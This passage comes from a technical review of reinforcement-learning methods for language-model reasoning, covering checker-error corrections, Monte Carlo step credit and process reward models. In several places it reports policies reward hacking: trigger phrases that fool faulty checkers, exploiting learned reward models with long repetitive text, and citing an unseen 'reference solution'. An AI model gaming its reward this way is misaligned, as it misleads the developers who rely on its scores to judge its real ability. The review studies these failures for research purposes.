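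The dispute affects how to read other experiments. Lv and colleagues also got their 72.0% with a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Egashira and colleagues used Qwen too, but they generated new sums and repeated their main results with OLMo.

### Correcting the update

If the error rates are known, training can replace the reward $r$ with

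$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong solution with probability $a=0.10$ and rejects a right one with probability $b=0.20$. The corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted solution and −0.14 for a rejected one. A right solution then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as with a perfect checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) tested such corrections, using known or estimated error rates, on simple control tasks and Atari games well before anyone applied them to language models.

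GRPO needs a modified version of this correction, because its advantage calculation would cancel the original, just as it cancelled the difference between two of the partial-credit rules earlier. Newer methods therefore correct the advantages after calculating them. Egashira and colleagues observe, however, that even this correction effectively changes the learning rate. It can make up for slow learning, but it also magnifies the noise when $J$ is small.

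The measured gains from correcting for a checker's errors vary. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the checker's error rates from a small set of labelled examples. With a learned reward model as the checker, it raised accuracy on the APPS programming problems from 9.0% to 10.5% for one small model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics from this kind of correction.

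Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also developed a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small judging model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers added false negatives that depended on an answer's format. With the checkers' natural errors, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

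Like the simple model, these corrections give every accepted solution the same value, so a trigger phrase still gets the same reward as a right answer. No one has tested them against errors that a policy can exploit. The version that needs only the false-negative rate also failed on references taken from the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

### Better checkers and repaired data

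A more direct remedy for false negatives is to send rejected answers to a second checker. Xu and colleagues did this in *TinyV* with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues' combination of rules and a judge added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Gains of this size are plausible because false negatives mostly slow learning. But the second checker can introduce false positives, and *TinyV* doesn't report how often its judge makes them. Another judge, xVerify, was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers but improved training by only 0.8 points.

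Developers can also train a judge to reject the tricks that policies find. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, this reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found short strings that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers need to repeat the training as policies discover new tricks.

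Some errors are easier to fix in the data than to handle during training. Rechecking the reference answers was the only remedy that worked against wrong references. When 50% of the references were wrong, none of the improved training algorithms tested in *Noisy Data is Destructive* came within 3 points of ordinary GRPO on clean data. Zhang used the sampled programs to find where the weak MBPP tests were likely to accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

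When a perfect checker exists but is impractical to use at every step, training can use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every ten steps mostly restored progress for triggers like "Certainly", but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept writing the trigger but combined it with correct work, so the faulty checker accepted everything and the perfect one provided the useful signal.

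Moya and colleagues prove that some such outside information is necessary. The training software computes its updates from the checker's verdicts, so its records would be identical whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Therefore, no analysis of those records alone is guaranteed to detect the errors, although a person who reads the answers can draw on other knowledge.

Their own method audits a sample of accepted answers and makes the errors it finds less likely. It also removes the part of this correction that would slow the growth in accepted answers, so probability tends to shift from accepted errors to correct answers. On the digit task, GRPO alone reached 2.2% accuracy. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised this to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. That task had one simple loophole, so a few audited examples could represent nearly all the errors.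 Programs with many unrelated bugs would probably need more audited examples.

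## Can a step's worth be measured by continuing from it many times?

To judge a point in a partial solution, the training software can have the policy finish the solution from there several times and check each result. The share of correct results is a Monte Carlo estimate (one based on random samples) of $V(s)$, the policy's chance of success from that point. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it.

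Suppose the policy succeeds in 6 of 8 continuations that start just before a step, and in 2 of 8 that start just after it. The step's credit is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{8}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{8}}\approx0.22$$

The true credit therefore probably lies between about −0.93 and −0.07. The step very likely lowered the chance of success, but we don't know by how much. Smaller effects take far more samples to measure. If a step lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%, it takes about 800 continuations from before the step and 800 from after it for the credit to be twice its standard error.

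Training can tolerate some of this noise, as long as the sign is usually right. *ForkGRPO* (2026) used school-level word problems to compare the signs of credits based on a few continuations with those based on 32. The signs agreed 74.4% of the time with two continuations and 92.3% with eight. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the small samples came from the same 32 continuations. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) simulated a stricter test, in which all eight attempts in a group had to get the right sign. When the attempts were of similar quality, passing took more than 512 samples per attempt. GRPO makes the problem worse by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences even when they are mostly noise.

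### VinePPO

PPO gets its values from a critic, the second model mentioned earlier, which estimates $V(s)$ at every token. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate these estimates are. They ran 256 continuations from each step of a 7-billion-weight model's solutions to MATH problems and treated the success rate as the true value. At best, the critic's estimate was within 0.05 of that value for about 65% of steps. For most of the training run, the critic picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same point about as often as random guessing would.

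The critic looked well trained by the usual measure, since its estimates explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the true values. One way to reconcile these results is that a critic can score well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps on the same problem.

VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO and replaces the critic with continuations:

1. The policy writes eight attempts at each of 64 problems.
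2. The software splits each attempt into steps, at line breaks for GSM8K and mostly at punctuation for MATH.
3. At each boundary, it feeds the text so far back to the policy and samples nine continuations. Their average reward is the value of that point.
4. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, the value after the step minus the value before it.
5. The update uses the original attempts and discards the continuations.

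One problem gives $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The solver needs the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$, but the policy tried to find $f(x)$ when $x=4$. That step got −0.6 and every later step got 0, including the wrong final answer, because the attempt had already failed. GRPO would have penalized all these steps equally. In another solution, the policy correctly simplified a fraction and got −0.3, then correctly added two fractions and got +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues say neither step was meaningfully wrong or insightful. With only nine continuations, swings of this size can easily occur by chance.

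The VinePPO experiments trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion weights, on each of two datasets, GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy of six methods in all four cases, and its lead was larger on MATH. Its accuracy also rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

Measuring steps this way requires extra sampling. A solution with eight steps needs 72 continuations, which together contain about as much text as 40 full solutions. For the larger model, a training step took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time, because it needed 2.8 times fewer training steps. The comparison with GRPO is less informative, because Kazemnejad and colleagues gave each method the same number of training attempts without counting the continuations.

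Continuations help most when a solution is decided early. In the earlier coin-toss example, the first choice decides the result. All continuations after it end the same way, so every later choice gets a credit of exactly zero, with no noise. If the last of ten choices decides the result instead, the value stays at 0.5 until the end. With nine continuations per boundary, each irrelevant choice then gets a credit with a standard error of 0.24, compared with ±0.5 under equal credit. Sampling 4.5 times as many ordinary attempts would reduce the noise by the same amount, but the continuations require about 50 times as much text. Real solutions seem closer to the first case. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success, and that estimates of that chance became more accurate towards the end of a solution.

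### Segments and trees

*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by using fewer boundaries. It counts the tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 90% and places a boundary after every five of them. This assumes that the value hardly changes over tokens the policy was almost certain to write. For the same reason, only the tokens below 90% receive the segment's credit.

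On GSM8K, SPO raised a 1.1-billion-weight model's accuracy to 56.7%, against 45.7% for GRPO. It also beat VinePPO with less sampling time. But when Guo and colleagues changed GRPO to update only the uncertain tokens, it reached 53.6%. That change achieved about 70% of SPO's gain over GRPO without using continuations to measure the value of any step.

Skipping confident tokens can leave the policy's most frequent mistakes unpenalized. In the `largest` example, the policy started from zero in three quarters of its attempts, so the faulty token would count as uncertain and SPO could penalize it. If the policy started from zero 95% of the time, SPO would not penalize that token, and only the rare attempts that started correctly could make the mistake less common.

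For longer solutions, SPO builds a tree. The policy writes six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 attempts. A segment's value is the average result of its branches, and its credit is that value minus the average for its siblings. Unlike VinePPO, SPO also trains on the continuations. Because the attempts share their earlier segments, the policy writes 258 segments instead of the 648 needed for separate attempts, if all segments are equally long.

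Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model this way, with solutions of at most 4,000 tokens, and tested it on MATH-500 with different length limits:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the length limit rises. The method mainly taught the model to reach answers in shorter responses, and there is little sign that the model could solve harder problems.

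Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, avoided extra sampling altogether. Their method, TEMPO, uses the fact that attempts in an ordinary GRPO group often begin with the same words. The value of a beginning is the average reward of the attempts that share it, and the advantage of token $t$ in attempt $i$ is

$$A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

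Say three of six attempts are correct. Those three and one wrong attempt begin with "Let", and the other two begin with "Suppose". Writing "Let" raises the value from 0.5 to 0.75, while writing "Suppose" lowers it to 0. "Let" then gets +1.5 in a correct attempt and −0.5 in the wrong one, where GRPO would give +1 and −1. "Suppose" gets −2 instead of −1.

This works only while attempts share exactly the same wording. Once an attempt differs from all the others, its value is its own final reward, so the token where it split off receives all the remaining local credit or blame. If the four "Let" attempts all differ at the next word, the incorrect one receives its blame at that word, even if its mistake comes 300 tokens later.

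TEMPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH to 87.0%, versus 82.4% for GRPO. With a larger model, it reached GRPO's best score about 1.4 times faster. But when Tran and colleagues varied the group size for the smaller model, the gains were only 0.5 to 2 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Removing or replacing a step

Another approach is to change a finished solution and see how this affects the answer. The token masking by Li and colleagues, described earlier, does this. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) masks whole sentences and measures how much less likely the later sentences and the answer become. It then works backwards from the answer to find the chain of sentences that supports the answer.

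This avoids generating continuations, but it assumes that the rest of the solution would have stayed the same. Solutions also repeat information. If one line derives $x=7$ and the next substitutes $x=7$, removing the first may hardly affect the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the correct answer from other steps after an important step was changed.

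*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) instead replaced a step with a corrupted version and let the model rewrite everything after it. A step scored highly if this usually made previously successful solutions fail. On ten questions, the average score was 0.41, and removing low-scoring steps raised it to 0.88, which suggests many steps were dispensable. But this method also needs repeated continuations, and its results depend on which replacement is used, since a model may notice an obvious error more easily than a subtle one.

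A step's influence on the answer also doesn't show whether the step was correct. In the $g(4)$ example, the wrong answer depends on the correct calculation $f(4)=5$. A method that penalizes the most influential parts of a failed attempt would probably penalize that calculation too.

### What the success rate measures

A Monte Carlo value is the chance that the current policy, continuing from this point, reaches an answer the checker accepts. It can differ from the truth of a step in either direction:

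| Step | Successes before | Successes after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a good method but makes a slip that the policy usually repairs | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | +0.375 |
| States something true that leads towards a route the policy finds hard | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | −0.5 |

The second row has the same numbers as the example at the start of this section, so the step there could have been true.

A false step can even receive nearly the maximum credit. In the earlier primes example, once the model has left out 2 and 7, counting 9 as a prime raises its chance of success from near 0 to near 1.

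*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines step correctness so that any solution with an incorrect step has a wrong final answer. This definition doesn't fit solutions that still reach the right answer because a later step corrects the mistake or because errors cancel out.

The success rate is still the right quantity for improving the current policy's average reward, because it is the $V(s)$ in the policy gradient. A hard route does lower this policy's chance of success. This becomes a problem later if training discourages a route that a better policy could have completed. Success rates have the same limitation when developers use them to label data for models that score steps, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024).

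The credit is causal only in a limited sense. Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that restarting from the same state and comparing a step with a specified alternative gives an unbiased estimate of the step's effect. But that effect depends on the alternative and on how the attempt continues. VinePPO in effect compares each step with the policy's average choice at that point, so a step the policy almost always writes gets almost no credit, even if no solution could succeed without it. Restarting is also easy only for plain text, since a coding agent would need its files and running programs restored.

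### Cheaper signals from inside the model

Several methods from 2026 estimate a token's importance from the model's own calculations. Li and colleagues developed a version of their masking method that needs less computation. It adds a little random noise to the tokens' internal representations and calculates how sensitive the answer is to each token. On the same five benchmarks, it averaged 53.2%, half a point below masking and 1.9 points above GRPO. Weighting tokens by the policy's uncertainty gave 52.5%.

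*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) does not use the added noise. It calculates how much a small change in each token's representation would affect the probability of the model's final answer, and gives the more influential tokens larger updates. Across five models, average accuracy was 3.6 points higher than with GRPO. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of one 8-billion-weight model rose from 36.7% to 47.8%, but with 30 problems and three attempts at each, that is only ten more correct attempts out of 90.

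The verdict still determines the direction of the update in these methods. Yang and colleagues use a copy of the model that can see a verified solution, but only to set the size of each update. When they instead trained the model to imitate the copy, so that the copy also determined the direction, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The model also began to cite a "reference solution" that it couldn't see.

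The most direct test at equal compute found little benefit from Monte Carlo credit. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (November 2026) added Monte Carlo step rewards to GRPO's outcome reward. The results differed little from plain GRPO when the step rewards had a low weight, and were worse when they had a high weight. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of benefit, since it made up only 4% of the update's mean squared size with four continuations. Updates that agreed more closely with a careful Monte Carlo reference didn't reliably train better models.

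SPO beat GRPO in the same training time, but much of its gain on GSM8K came from skipping confident tokens, which plain GRPO didn't do. The November experiments used short solutions, where equal credit already works fairly well, so they don't show whether continuations are worth the extra compute on longer ones.

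## Can a model be trained to score each step?

A process reward model (PRM) reads a solution and scores each step. This takes much less compute than generating dozens of continuations. A good PRM could also give a low score to a false step that happens to lead to the right answer, which checking the answer or sampling continuations would not do.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A right answer can rest on faulty reasoning, as in the earlier primes example. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens on GSM8K. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways. Each version chose its answer from 96 attempts, by majority vote or with a reward model, and people then checked every step in 200 of its correct solutions.

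| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a reasoning mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Rewards for final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

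Training on final answers produced about as many right answers as imitation did, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. With final-answer training, 19.8% of the right answers were counted as having faulty reasoning, but that figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one had to.

The PRM did barely better than the reward model trained only on outcomes. The outcome-trained model's scores agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the outcomes it was trained on. On short arithmetic problems, a mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, so learning to predict whether the answer is correct may largely amount to learning to spot mistakes. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to GSM8K.

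*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare several models' MATH-500 solutions with reference solutions. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. The paper attributes this to the many possible answers to a mathematics problem, which make bad reasoning unlikely to reach the right one. But when models judged which of two replies was better, the justification was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's.

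Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of questions and guesses on the rest. With two possible answers, a quarter of its right answers are guesses, compared with about one in 1,500 when there are a thousand equally likely answers.

But a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning without guessing, for example when two errors cancel out. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions in which one of the Qwen team's 7-billion-weight models had reached the right answer. A substantial share contained mistakes, and the share was larger for harder problems. MATH was one of the four datasets, so the large number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation. The models and the readers also differed. Stronger models probably make fewer slips, and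 a judge that compares a whole solution with a reference may miss one that a person checking line by line would mark.

### Where the labels come from

A PRM usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, give the model a problem and a solution, and read the score at the last token of each step. As Lambert explains, training compares scores with labels only at these tokens. The model processes tokens from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on later steps.

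The first labels came from human annotators, whom Uesato and colleagues asked to mark the first step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the answer. They counted every earlier step as correct and every later one as incorrect. After discarding about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or found a problem ambiguous, they had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) scaled this up to PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on solutions to MATH problems. They found that a PRM picked out correct solutions better than an outcome-trained reward model. But Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the expensive human labels in PRM800K are wrong.

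Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced the annotators with the Monte Carlo estimates described in the previous section. In the Qwen team's version, a model continues the solution eight times from each step, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. A "soft" label instead records the share of continuations that do.

OmegaPRM, introduced in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, needs fewer continuations because it finds the first mistake by binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them succeeds, it searches the second half next; otherwise it searches the first half. For a 16-step solution, this takes about four checks instead of 16. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree searches of this kind as the most effective way to produce step labels at scale.

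Developers can also ask a language model whether each step is correct, or use no step labels at all. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains an outcome reward model of a special form:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y$ is a solution, $\pi_\theta$ is the reward model (itself a language model), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training makes the total high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones. Each term in the sum then serves as the reward for its token. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 60% and the reference model gives it 30%, the token earns $\beta\log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. On MATH, this method beat a baseline similar to Math-Shepherd while using less than 1/38 as much training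 data.

PRIME (2025) uses these token rewards in reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the reward model on the checker's verdicts for each new batch of attempts, then combines the token rewards with the outcome reward. These updates let the reward model adapt as the policy changes. But the verdicts directly constrain only the sum of the token rewards, so a harmless token can still receive credit that belongs to another. CodeRL's critic, which also learned from labels for whole programs, had the same weakness.

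Researchers are still trying new sources of labels. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) takes them from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Each step's label measures the model's confidence in that routing. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other schemes that don't start with step labels, including one that derives them from whether the final answer was right.

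### Why continuation labels mislead

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each of four sets of labels and tested each PRM in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM scored eight finished solutions by multiplying the scores of each solution's steps, and the solution with the highest score was chosen. In ProcessBench, the PRM had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on solutions with and without errors.

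| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels scored highest at finding mistakes, even though it was trained on the fewest solutions. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four ProcessBench datasets, it found the mistake in 29.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 12.1% for the PRM trained on Qwen's continuations. The latter did better in the best-of-8 test, but neither beat a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

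The Qwen team attributes the poor ProcessBench scores to the difference between a step's chance of leading to success and whether the step is true. Labelling a step correct when at least one of eight continuations succeeds can mislabel both false and true steps. If the model repairs a false step in 20% of its continuations, the step has an 83% chance of being labelled correct. If a true step belongs to a hard problem that the model finishes only 5% of the time, the step has a 66% chance of being labelled incorrect because all eight continuations fail.

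Requiring more successes would catch more false steps but reject more true ones. When the Qwen team tried this, both test scores fell as the threshold rose. Scores improved when the team kept only the solutions where the continuations and a judging model agreed on the location of the first mistake. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on that portion did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for all the data. The team's final 7-billion-weight PRM, trained on a larger dataset with the same filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in the best-of-8 test.

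ProcessBench also includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, the case that motivated PRMs. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the mistake in 3.8% of these solutions, averaged over the four datasets, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. The Qwen team's largest PRM, with 72 billion weights, reached 58.1%. Two PRMs built with the method behind PRIME reached 23.5% and 27.4%.

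Some PRMs seem to score mainly the final answer. Four of the PRMs tested gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. A policy trained on such scores would get little information about its reasoning beyond what an answer check provides.

### Choosing a solution is easier than training on the score

When a PRM only chooses among finished solutions, the policy doesn't change. If one attempt in a thousand contains a trick that fools the PRM, fewer than 1% of groups of eight include such an attempt. When the PRM supplies rewards for training, each success makes the trick more common, as with the trigger phrases in the section on checker errors.

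Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, used PRMs both to select solutions and to train a policy. When selecting from 128 solutions per problem, an ordinary PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels picked a correct one for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, against 49.2% for an outcome-trained reward model. When they trained a policy on scores from the same kind of PRM without also checking the final answer, the reward rose quickly but accuracy fell, as the policy learned to write long, repetitive text.

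*DeepSeek-R1* also considers PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It reports trying PRMs and dropping them for three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since labels from models may be unsatisfactory and labels from people don't scale. Finally, a policy will exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more resources and complicates the whole procedure.

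Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured what happens when a PRM replaces the answer check. They trained models of two sizes with each kind of reward, using the Qwen team's 7-billion-weight PRM and multiplying the scores of all the steps:

| Model and test | Trained on answer checks | Trained on PRM scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, GSM8K | 71.1% | 31.2% |
| 1.5 billion weights, MATH-500 | 39.8% | 14.2% |
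| 7 billion weights, GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| 7 billion weights, MATH-500 | 61.7% | 61.0% |

The two figures in the first result, which Gupta and Joshi write as 71.11 → 31.16, come from separate runs and don't show a decline during one run. The larger model's scores hardly differed. Size may not be the only reason, because Agrawal and colleagues updated all the weights of the smaller model but only a small set of added weights in the larger one, which probably limited how far the larger model could drift.

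To check whether the high scores reflected the quality of the solutions, Agrawal and colleagues had a second PRM, from Math-Shepherd, grade the small model's solutions to hard problems. The model trained on PRM scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. A model trained with Agrawal and colleagues' own method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Wrong solutions with high scores were generally longer, had more steps, and overused certain stock words. Gupta and Joshi cite another case in which 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when the responses were rephrased.

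The same PRM reward helped when answer checks gave the model little to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues also trained the small model on only the 2,969 MATH problems for which every attempt had failed after a first round of GRPO. The model then scored 49.4% on GSM8K when trained on answer checks and 64.5% when trained on PRM scores. Answer checks seldom produce a gradient on such problems, so even a flawed PRM score can improve training.

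Uesato and colleagues had also trained a policy on PRM scores, with no sign of collapse. Their model made reasoning mistakes in 3.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.4% after training on an outcome-trained reward model. At each step, the software sampled 96 candidates and kept the one with the highest score, and the policy then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. This process ran for at most five rounds, which gave the policy much less opportunity to find and amplify tricks for raising its score than hundreds of updates would.

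Multiplying the step scores also discards information about where a mistake is, so this use of a PRM doesn't assign credit to steps.

### Taking the worst step instead of the sum

If training adds up the step scores, a policy can earn more by writing more steps. PURE (2025) therefore values each point in a solution by the lowest score still to come. Suppose a PRM scores four steps as follows, and the third is wrong:

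| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum of this and later scores | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest of this and later scores | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A correct solution with three steps, each scoring 0.9, has a sum of 2.7, so adding the scores ranks it below the flawed solution. Three harmless restatements of the problem, each scoring 0.95, would raise the flawed solution's sum to 5.65, but its lowest score would still be 0.2, below the correct solution's 0.9.

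However, the lowest score doesn't isolate the mistake, because steps 1 and 2 receive the same 0.2 as step 3 although both are sound. Summing the scores is worse, since it gives the wrong step more than the correct one after it. The rule also gives high rewards to very short, harmless responses, and a single harmless sentence would get 0.95. PURE can combine its step rewards with an answer check, and according to Zhang, Shan and colleagues, the PURE paper warns that the method becomes prone to reward hacking without the check.

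### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues developed conditional reward modelling, in which a step's reward depends on how much it changes the estimated chance of success. Their model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the solution is still sound after step $t$ and the reward for the step are

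$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr),\qquad r_t=\log S(t)-\log S(t-1)=\log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr).$$

If we treat the four scores above as values of $1-h$, the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.72, then to 0.14 and 0.13. The rewards are −0.11, −0.22, −1.61 and −0.11, so most of the penalty falls on the third step. Adding padding steps can't increase the total reward, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive.

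The rewards add up to the logarithm of the final estimate, $\log S(T)$. In theory, adding differences of this kind to a correct outcome reward doesn't change which policy is best. But without an answer check, the total reflects only the model's prediction that the solution is right, and a policy could learn to inflate it.

In their experiments it didn't do so noticeably. A 7-billion-weight model trained without an answer check reached 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary PRM and 76.0% for PURE. With an answer check added, the order changed:

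| Method with an answer check | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 81.2% | 26.6% | 16.6% |
| PURE | 82.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Conditional reward modelling | 80.4% | 33.3% | 26.6% |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the differences there amount to a few problems. The policy was also Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which may have seen much of MATH-500 before. Still, the results suggest that the design of a step reward matters more when no answer check is available.

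### Keeping the outcome in charge

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) keeps the answer check and uses PRM scores mainly to compare wrong solutions with one another. Its method, PROGRS, averages each solution's step scores and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring steps. For a wrong solution, it then subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in the group. Finally, PROGRS multiplies the result by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual outcome advantage.

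In one of their examples, the policy had to find the largest value of an expression in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument was tidy, and the PRM scored it 0.736. The wrong solutions in the group averaged 0.643, so this one received a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting.

A 1.5-billion-weight model trained this way reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards with the same number of attempts. Without the subtraction it reached 67.8%, so raw PRM scores did not help. With a 7-billion-weight model, PROGRS did best on three of six benchmarks and trailed outcome rewards on the other three. The comparison also leaves out most of the computation needed to run the PRM.

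The subtraction changes the average update because it applies only to wrong solutions. Giving all wrong solutions the same bonus makes them more likely, and the subtraction removes that effect. This probably explains more of the improvement than the lower noise does. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, which would be true if they subtracted a constant from every solution.

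PROGRS also gives each solution a single number. It can favour a wrong solution with better steps over a wrong one with worse steps, and it provides a gradient when every attempt fails. But it doesn't give the better steps within a solution more credit than the others.

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the PRM only when every attempt fails. This is common on hard problems. Before training, the 1.5-billion-weight model failed all eight attempts on 45.6% of MATH prompts. In such a group, each step's value is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and its advantage compares that value with the average over all steps in the group.

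Summing the scores from each step to the end gives different steps different credit, but some of the difference comes only from a step's position. Suppose every attempt has four steps and every step scores 0.5. The sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which normalize to advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training would then reinforce the first step and penalize the last, although the PRM scored them equally.

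VeriGate raised the small model's score on GSM8K from 71.1% to 72.1% and on MATH-500 from 39.8% to 41.6%. The paper reports average relative gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for the larger one. Most of the 12% comes from AIME, where the larger model's score rose from 6.7% to 10%, or from two problems out of 30 to three.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, do without a specially trained PRM. A general-purpose language model reads each solution, sometimes several times with a vote, and lists the wrong steps. In one setting, a right answer earns every token 2 points and a wrong answer earns 0, and each token in a wrong step loses 1 point:

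| | Token in a sound step | Token in a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |

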